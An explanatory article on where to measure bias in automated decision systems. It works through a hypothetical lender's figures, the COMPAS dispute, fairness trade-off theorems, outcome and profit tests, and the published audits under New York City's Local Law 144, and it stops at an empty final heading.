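# Where to measure bias in automated decision systems: outputs, inputs or internals

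## What does it mean to measure bias in a system's outputs, inputs or internals?

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, such as whether to advance a job application, approve a loan or open a welfare investigation. Many rely on a model, a mathematical rule that an algorithm derives from records of past cases. Bias here means an objectionable difference in how the system treats social groups or in what they get from it. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) distinguishes this from statistical bias, in which an estimate's average differs from the true value, as when a retailer's predicted delivery times run a few hours early for all customers, whatever their group.

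Researchers, regulators and companies look for bias between groups in a system's outputs, inputs or internals. The outputs are the decisions or scores the system gives people. The inputs are the data the model learns from and the information the system receives about a person. The internals are the code, the model's parameters and its intermediate computations.

### One loan decision from start to finish

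*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a loan-approval system as its running example. The lender first chooses whose records to collect, such as those of previous applicants or of everyone in the state who has a credit card. For each person, it gathers facts such as income, occupation and debt history. It also records whether the person repaid or defaulted, which is the label the model will learn to predict. Staff then clean the data. They may fill a gap in someone's credit history with an estimate, or merge medical specialities into the single category "physician".

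People make choices at every one of these steps, and the choice of label matters most. Barocas and colleagues point out, for example, that creditworthiness is an idea lenders constructed to decide whom to lend to, rather than a property people simply have or lack. Input measurement begins with the records and the labels, before any model exists.

Training comes next. In Suresh and Guttag's illustration the team has 1,000 examples and uses 600 for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how much each fact counts, so that the predictions come close to the labels. In a simple scoring model the result looks like this:

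score = g(w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × postcode + …)

Each w is a weight, and the postcode enters the sum as a number, for example 1 for a certain district and 0 for any other. The function g converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the chance of repayment. A neural network chains many layers of such sums, and its activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Measuring bias in a system's internals means examining the weights, the activations or the surrounding program code.

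To turn scores into decisions, the lender must either pick a threshold and approve everyone at or above it, or sort applicants into bands such as low risk, unsure and high risk. The same scores produce different approvals at a threshold of 0.6 than at 0.7. The lender usually chooses how to convert the scores after training, so someone who inspects only the model's weights will not see that choice.

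A loan officer may then follow the recommendation or override it. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag give the example of a judge who interprets a defendant's risk score in a way the designers did not foresee. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, describes organisations that adopt tools to help staff and later let the tools decide alone.

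Anyone measuring outcomes needs to state whether they are measuring the score, the recommendation or the final answer to the applicant. These can differ, and some settings have many more stages. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the book by Barocas and colleagues, cites the sociologist Lauren Rivera's study of elite consulting, banking and law firms, where hiring had about nine stages. Counting outcomes only at the résumé screen would leave the other stages unmeasured.

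The decision also affects the records used to train the next model. A bank that charges more interest to people with a high predicted risk makes them more likely to default, and it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

There is some dispute over whether measuring a system's internals counts as measuring bias at all. *Testing discrimination in practice*, by Barocas and colleagues, argues that fairness belongs to actions, outputs and decision processes, and that it makes no sense to call a model fair or unfair in itself. Its example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Researchers have found cultural stereotypes in them, but an embedding isn't used to decide anything about anyone until someone builds it into a product. If this is right, a suspicious weight inside a lending model is not an injustice on its own. It may still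 be good evidence of why the decisions come out as they do, and the paper also calls for researchers to uncover such mechanisms, since a remedy aimed at the wrong one may do nothing.

### Three things called "inputs"

The word "inputs" causes much confusion because people use it for the training records, the labels attached to those records, and the facts supplied about a new applicant, and each of these can be sound while the others are faulty.

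The usual worry about training records is who is in them. Suresh and Guttag describe a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which pregnant people make up perhaps 5%. Even if the researchers sample perfectly, the model will probably be less reliable for pregnant patients, because it has fewer examples to learn from. Records that represent people in Boston well may also be a poor match for people in Indianapolis. An auditor can check for this kind of mismatch by comparing the people in the records with the people the organisation will use the system on.

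Labels can be wrong no matter how many records a dataset contains. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, and the model improves when she adds more records of women who had heart attacks. Her co-worker finds that his model for rating job candidates marks women down, but collecting more data on women doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ratings carry the same prejudice. Both models produced unfavourable results for women, and the colleagues could not have worked out from the outputs alone which repair would work.

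Barocas and colleagues consider errors in labels more dangerous than errors in other recorded facts. If the label distorts what the designers care about, the predictions will inherit the distortion, whereas an error elsewhere may or may not affect them. In criminal risk assessment, for example, nobody can observe directly who committed a crime, so developers use arrests as the label, which then reflects the pattern of policing. A model that predicts whether a defendant will appear in court does not have this problem, because the court knows who turned up.

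The system receives facts about a new applicant only when it is in use. A lender could have flawless historical records and still give the model a credit file that mixes up two people. A fact may also be recorded more harshly for some people than for others. Suresh and Guttag mention factories that count workers' errors. The site with the strictest monitoring will show the most errors, whatever the quality of the work. Even a correct fact may reveal the applicant's group, as a postcode often does.

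Checking for accuracy is therefore only part of measuring bias in inputs. An auditor who looked only for mistakes would miss what Suresh and Guttag call "historical bias", in which the data describe the world correctly but the model still does harm because that world is unequal.

### Tests that change the input and measure the output

Paired testing, a common method, seems to belong under both inputs and outputs, because an investigator submits cases that differ only in a signal of race, sex or a similar characteristic and compares the decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested human recruiters this way. They answered job advertisements with pairs of fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name, such as Emily or Greg on one and Lakisha or Jamal on the other. The résumés with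 White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks.

The researchers altered an input and measured callbacks. Because they wrote the résumés, the experiment could not show whether employers normally receive accurate information about applicants. They also never saw how any employer reached a decision. A paired test therefore measures outcomes while controlling inputs. Barocas and colleagues regard it as a test of "blindness", meaning whether the decision-maker uses the characteristic directly. They add that Bertrand and Mullainathan gave both résumés in a pair the same kind of neighbourhood, so the experiment would not have detected any penalty that employers attach to an address.

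### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic for which law or ethics restricts differential treatment. For lending in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, along with income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation under the Act, explains in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that a statistically sound credit-scoring system may still use age as an input if it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The system may not use any of the other listed attributes as inputs.

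A proxy is a permitted input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. (Suresh and Guttag use the word more broadly, for any measurable stand-in for an idea, such as a credit score for creditworthiness. Here it has only the narrower meaning.) Because of proxies, deleting the "race" column from a dataset does little to stop a model from using race. Barocas and colleagues note that a model can reconstruct the missing attribute from enough other facts about a person.

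American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Amazon's free same-day delivery illustrates the difference. Investigators found in 2016 that in many US cities the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of White residents. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighbourhoods on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas and colleagues discuss the case as a question of fairness rather than a legal ruling, but the same distinction applies. Amazon's reply answers a charge of unequal treatment without addressing the unequal effect.

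The two doctrines call for different evidence. To show disparate treatment, an investigator needs evidence that the attribute, or a proxy for it, influenced the decision. She can look for it in the information the system receives, in how the model uses that information, in the designers' documents, or in a paired test. To show disparate impact, she starts by counting decisions by group, which she can do without examining the model. But the count alone doesn't settle the case. Under the older credit rule, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a lender could defend a practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. To assess that defence, the investigator returns to the data and the model.

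The distinction has recently become legally important for American lenders. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact, which credit regulations call the "effects test", from its rule. The new text covers neutral criteria only when they are proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people on a protected basis. A challenge to a lender that scores postcodes could previously begin with its approval figures, but the challenger must now also show why the lender uses postcodes. The change took effect in July 2026, though NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, notes that disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and, in some states, under state law. The rule's future is uncertain. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against it on October 29, when another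 was already pending.

### A lender with 2,000 test cases

The examples from here on use an invented lender. It tests its model on 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, which differ in a protected attribute. All 2,000 people received loans in the past, and an independent check has established who repaid them. The lender runs the model on their old applications and records whom it would approve.

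| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repayers (people who repay if they get the loan) | 600 | 600 |
| Repayers the model approves | 450 | 390 |
| Non-repayers the model approves | 50 | 30 |

Real lenders seldom have such a table because they see repayment only for the people they approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The example avoids it by assuming that everyone once had a loan.

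The table omits two facts. The model rejects 210 repayers in group B, and the lender's records, which supply the labels, wrongly list 60 of them as defaulters. The model also gives weight to a postcode that predicts a person's group.

An auditor who counts the model's approvals, one who compares the lender's records with what people actually paid, and one who reads the model's weights will reach different verdicts on this lender, even if none of them makes a mistake. The first auditor's estimate of the model's errors will also change if she takes repayment data from the lender's records instead of the independent check.

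## What do the rates of favourable decisions and errors show?

An auditor who counts the lender's approvals starts with the selection rate, the share of each group that gets a loan. The model approves 500 of the 1,000 people in group A (450 repayers and 50 non-repayers) and 420 of the 1,000 in group B, so the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

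impact ratio = 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84

The lender passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

The ratio takes no account of luck. An employer who picks five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but picking one more woman would lift it to 0.8. Auditors therefore add a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use this version, where s is a group's selection rate, n its size and p̂ the selection rate of both groups together:

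z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

For the lender, p̂ is 0.46 and z = 0.08 ÷ 0.0223, or about 3.6. If the model approved both groups at the same rate, chance alone would produce a gap large enough to push z past the usual cut-off of 1.96 about one time in twenty, and a gap as large as the lender's about one time in 3,000.

Bommasani and colleagues follow the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 to find adverse impact. An employer with the lender's figures would not meet both conditions, even though chance is a very poor explanation for the gap.

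The result also depends on which decisions the auditor pools. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million job applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored based on how applicants played online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which easily passes the test. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When the researchers did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, even after correcting for the large number of tests. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them.

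### Counting errors as well as approvals

Selection rates leave out whether the applicants would have repaid. If fewer people in group B could afford a loan, a lower approval rate might reflect ordinary caution. The equal opportunity gap deals with this by comparing only qualified people, here the repayers:

equal opportunity gap = 450/600 − 390/600 = 75% − 65% = 10 percentage points

Both groups contain 600 repayers, so a difference in creditworthiness can't explain the gap. If the model approved group B's repayers as often as group A's, 60 more of them would get loans.

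The auditor can also start from the approvals and ask how many of those borrowers repay. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.42 | Passes the four-fifths rule (0.84), fails the z-test (3.6) |
| Repayers who get a loan | 75% | 65% | Unequal |
| Non-repayers who get a loan | 12.5% | 7.5% | Unequal |
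| Repayment among those approved | 90% | 92.9% | Unequal |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule but fails every criterion that requires equality. The evidence is weakest for the last row, where a z-test comparing 90% with 92.9% gives a z-score of only about 1.5, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 these measures led to opposite conclusions about COMPAS, a tool sold by the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk", so a false positive is a person rated higher risk who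 was not arrested again within two years, and a false negative is a person rated low risk who was.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, as a share of people with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| False negatives, as a share of people with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| New arrests, as a share of people with a higher-risk rating | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

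ProPublica concluded from the false positives and false negatives that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe pointed to the bottom row, where a higher-risk rating was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. In its view, the rating therefore meant the same thing for everyone. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score had about the same chance of a new arrest.

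ProPublica's data contained a mistake that neither side noticed. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the reporters had dropped people they could not follow for two years, but only if those people had no new arrest. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the file and raised the rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they count only people without a new arrest, and it barely changes the false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The predictive values fall to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for White defendants, which makes them slightly less equal than the figures Northpointe relied on.

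### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things no imperfect tool could deliver together. The obstacle is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. In ProPublica's file it was 51% for Black and 39% for White defendants. (These are rates of arrest, which also depend on where police make arrests.) Write p for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then in any group:

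FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of the rates. Correct positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the share of the group who are false positives. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who could have been false positives, gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ.

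In a lending example, "positive" now means approval. Suppose the lender meets a new group, C, with 480 repayers among 1,000 people, and matches its rates for group A on two measures. It approves 75% of repayers, and 90% of approved borrowers repay. It therefore approves 360 repayers and 40 non-repayers. Those 40 are 7.7% of group C's 520 non-repayers, compared with 12.5% in group A. To raise the 7.7%, the lender would have to approve more non-repayers. That would lower the repayment rate unless it also approved more repayers, which would raise their approval rate above 75%.

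A related theorem covers the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for repayers in every group, and the same average score for defaulters in every group. (Their own examples are bail, advertising and medicine, but the mathematics is the same.) Let y be the repayers' average score and x the defaulters'. In a group where a share p repays, the average score is py + (1 − p)x. Calibration makes that average equal to p, which rearranges to:

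(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

For any given x and y, only one value of p fits, so two groups with different base rates can't both satisfy the equation. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the model predicts every case correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result holds for human judges and loan officers too.

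*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a way to keep COMPAS's scores calibrated while giving its risk categories equal error rates. By Chouldechova's equation, the categories must then have unequal predictive values, which is possible even when the underlying scores are calibrated. A simpler method is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds that separate thresholds can equalise error rates, but no single threshold can. In American lending, though, a threshold that depended on race would break the ban on using race in the decision.

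Which criterion to relax depends partly on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It also points out that in criminal justice the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups, so the conflict between criteria is not limited to race.

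Calibration matters because, without it, the same rating can correspond to different risks in different groups. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk COMPAS rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who reads the rating the same way for both will overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

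The invented lender can't use any of this as a defence. Its two groups have the same base rate, 60%, so it is mathematically possible to equalise both its error rates and its repayment rates.

### Do approved members of one group perform better?

Economists have long used the repayment rate among approved borrowers to test for discrimination. In 1957 Gary Becker argued that if a lender demands more of minority applicants, the few who get loans will be unusually safe and will repay more often than other borrowers. To run this "outcome test", an auditor needs only each borrower's group and repayment record, and no data on the people the lender refused. Group B's approved borrowers repay 92.9% of the time and group A's 90%, which is the pattern Becker described.

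A repayment rate can mislead because it averages over everyone who got a loan, while discrimination of this kind concerns people at the margin, who only just get a loan or just miss one. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate this with police searches. Suppose White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches of White drivers succeed 75% of the time and their searches of Black drivers 50%, so the outcome test suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same 10% threshold to everyone.

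Adding the rate of decisions doesn't always reveal which group faces discrimination. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband on 39% of those they search, while the figures for "blue" drivers are 64% and 44%. These rates could arise if the bar for a search were a 30% chance of carrying contraband for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would discriminate against red drivers. They could also arise from bars of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, if guilty and innocent blue drivers were easier to tell apart, and that would discriminate against blue drivers. More data on the same four rates couldn't show which explanation is correct.

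One response is to assume something about how risk varies within each group. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proved that a group with both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate faces a stricter bar, provided that the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repayment goes up. This condition tends to hold when repayment is about equally hard to predict in both groups, and they found it approximately true in data from lending, law school, bail and policing. But it can fail. In their counterexample, the lender uses the same 50% bar for everyone, yet approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, with repayment rates of 62% and 67% respectively.

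The invented lender fits Gaebler and Goel's pattern, since group B is approved less often and repays more often. If their assumption holds and the small repayment gap isn't due to chance, the model applies a stricter standard to group B. This could happen even with one threshold for all applicants, if the model's scores understate how likely group B applicants are to repay.

Auditors who have the decision-maker's scores can examine borderline cases more directly. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of academic peer review, examines only papers with scores close to the acceptance threshold. It infers discrimination against a group only if both the acceptance rates and the papers' later success indicate it. The method needs enough borderline cases, and someone has to decide how close to the threshold a score must be to count as borderline.

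*Testing discrimination in practice* partly defends the use of averages. A test confined to people near the bar doesn't examine why others are far from it. If most of one group's applicants are far below the bar because of poor schools or earlier refusals of credit, a crude average may reveal that disadvantage when a more precise test of people near the bar would not.

### Comparing profits

Another test that goes back to Becker is meant to avoid the margin problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the profit on loans to different groups instead of the default rate. Default rates can differ between groups even when a lender judges everyone by the same standard. But a lender that sets each interest rate to cover the borrower's risk should expect roughly the same return on every loan, so a group's average return should be close to the return on loans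 to its borrowers at the margin. If one group's loans are more profitable, the lender is probably charging that group too much for its risk.

The researchers applied this to 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. They added up each group's monthly repayments and calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which those repayments are worth the sum lent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable terms relative to their risk, while women got unfavourable ones.

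This reading assumes that the lender is indifferent to risk, but this platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, as a cautious lender would. Taking this into account strengthens the result, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups.

Coots and colleagues then looked for the cause. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same information, without race or sex. It underestimated defaults among Black borrowers and overestimated them among women. Adding race and sex corrected the errors, but using the corrected model would have been illegal, and would have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

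The profit test measures pricing and provides little information about approval. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random and charged the rest fairly would pass it. The platform's data also contained only estimates of race and sex based on names, which may have made differences between groups harder to detect.

### The case for measuring outcomes

The strongest reason to measure outcomes is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the cause of bias in advance. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods to exclude the people who live there. An analyst who compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no racial gap, because she has controlled for the factor the lender used to discriminate. Counting approvals by race would reveal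 the gap. Similarly, the pymetrics games contained no overt demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model it built. The adverse impact appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues counted the recommendations for each job.

Outcome measurement also works on systems that outsiders can't inspect or that nobody can interpret. The COMPAS formula was a trade secret, but ProPublica needed only scores and arrest records. An underwriting model may use thousands of variables, but the profit test requires only the borrowers' groups and their payments. The same calculations apply to a loan officer's decisions, so an organisation can compare its software with the people it replaced. However, good figures don't guarantee that a system is fair.

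Outcome figures can also be used to estimate harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives the maximum penalty to defendants rated high-risk and the minimum to the rest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the maximum and the minimum, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the maximum sentence is ten months longer than the minimum, the COMPAS gap of 21.4 percentage points means that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two months longer on average than White defendants.

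## Why can a system pass an audit of its outcomes and still be biased?

An auditor of outcomes has to choose which decisions to combine and know which group each person belongs to. A mistake about either can let a system pass when it should fail. More complete records and more careful arithmetic would correct these mistakes, but the audit would still miss some kinds of bias, because the decisions don't contain the facts needed to detect them.

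### Adding different jobs together

Suppose an employer uses one screening tool for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63, against group B | 4.4 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.44, against group A | 3.8 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

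The tool strongly favours group A in job 1 and group B in job 2. When the auditor pools the jobs, the gaps nearly cancel, and the employer passes both the four-fifths rule and the z-test. The tool's preference for group B in job 2 doesn't help a group B applicant for job 1. The pymetrics software likewise passed overall but showed adverse impact in many individual positions.

Pooling can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the tool selects 80% of all applicants for job 1 and 20% of all applicants for job 2, whatever their group. If 150 people from group A apply for job 1 and 50 for job 2, while group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B. The impact ratio is 0.54, although the tool selects both groups at the same rate for each job.

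The best argument for pooling is that single jobs often attract too few applicants. If job 1 had only ten applicants from each group, selecting eight from one and five from the other would give the same ratio of 0.63, but z would be 1.4, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance. The pooled figure varies less by chance, and it's reasonable to want to know how each group fares overall. An auditor can avoid most of the trouble by publishing both the pooled figure and the figures for each job.

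### What New York City makes auditors calculate

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented test of compulsory outcome auditing. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

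The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out the calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate" instead of the selection rate. This is the share of each category that scores above the whole sample's median. In the rule's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 44.7 divided by 54.3, or 0.82.

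An auditor can compare how many people in each group score above the median without knowing any employer's cut-off, but the result may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, take a test, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 16 of them belong to group A, the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the gap at every point in the range of scores, which would solve this problem.

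The rule also lets an auditor combine records from several employers and, as Gerchick and colleagues note, from different jobs. The two-job employer above could therefore publish its 0.95 and comply.

Local Law 144 also doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool under that law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### What the published audits contained

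Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city kept no public collection that they knew of, so they searched the websites of employers and auditors. They saved copies because some new audits replaced old ones at the same address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for each tool and job separately. They copied the results into one dataset and checked every entry against the original.

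Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and the researchers couldn't identify the data used in the remaining 9%. Some of the test data was useless for judging how a tool treats real people. In one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and in another every group had exactly the same selection rate.

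Real records had problems too, because readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of audits. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to share some underlying results. This is permissible because employers can pool their data, but a JetBlue applicant learns little about JetBlue from the pooled results.

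At least one impact ratio fell below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the 386 ratios they collected were above 0.8. These findings can both be true because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ones can affect many audits.

Some low ratios come from tiny groups. In DCWP's worked example of a résumé screener, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which prevents these false alarms but leaves some Indigenous applicants without a result. Combining several years of records for the same job would be better if the tool hasn't changed.

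### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex. The rule leaves these applicants out of the calculation and only requires the auditor to report how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included.

To see how much this could matter, the researchers asked what would happen if everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. If x people are missing, that group's selection rate must lie between these limits:

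lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. In DCWP's résumé example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, so the ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. Another 250 people are of unknown race or sex. If all of them were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

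If just 22 of the 250 were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the White selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8 and the tool would no longer pass. The 250 would not all need to belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely.

Across the published audits that disclosed the number of missing people, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the researchers' one-group assumption. The figure was 28% when they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else. Both percentages count possible failures, and the true number may be much lower.

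Auditors can narrow the uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 125 of the 250, at most 125 could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.64, which is still too low to be sure that the tool passes. One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

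### Audits that nobody can find

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. The low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So an employer can be required to audit software that another employer can use without an audit.

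The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. The employer might not use such software, or it might have commissioned an audit and kept a bad result private. It has a financial reason to do so, because the largest possible fine is $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more. The published ratios may therefore be better than those of hiring software in general.

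Enforcement has done little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

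DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Its publisher, DCI Consulting Group, conducts many of the bias audits itself.

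The department has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Stricter enforcement should make more audits public, but they will still use the same pooled data and median scores unless the city changes the rule.

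### One tool in a longer process

Small gaps at several stages can compound into a large one. For example, a hiring process might have a résumé screen, a video interview and a final interview, each with an impact ratio of 0.85 against group B. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but a candidate must get through all three, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61.

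People can also introduce a disparity when they act on a tool's advice. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research on Kentucky's courts, where introducing a risk assessment tool benefited White defendants more than Black defendants. The researchers found that the tool was no more racially biased than judges' own discretion, but that judges in mostly White rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. An auditor who tested only the risk scores would have missed this difference.

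The remedy is to count from the first application to the final decision as well as at each stage. An employer usually has the records for this, although the vendor may not. The result will include the choices of human interviewers. According to Wright and colleagues, no law requires employers to disclose bias in those choices.

### People who never apply

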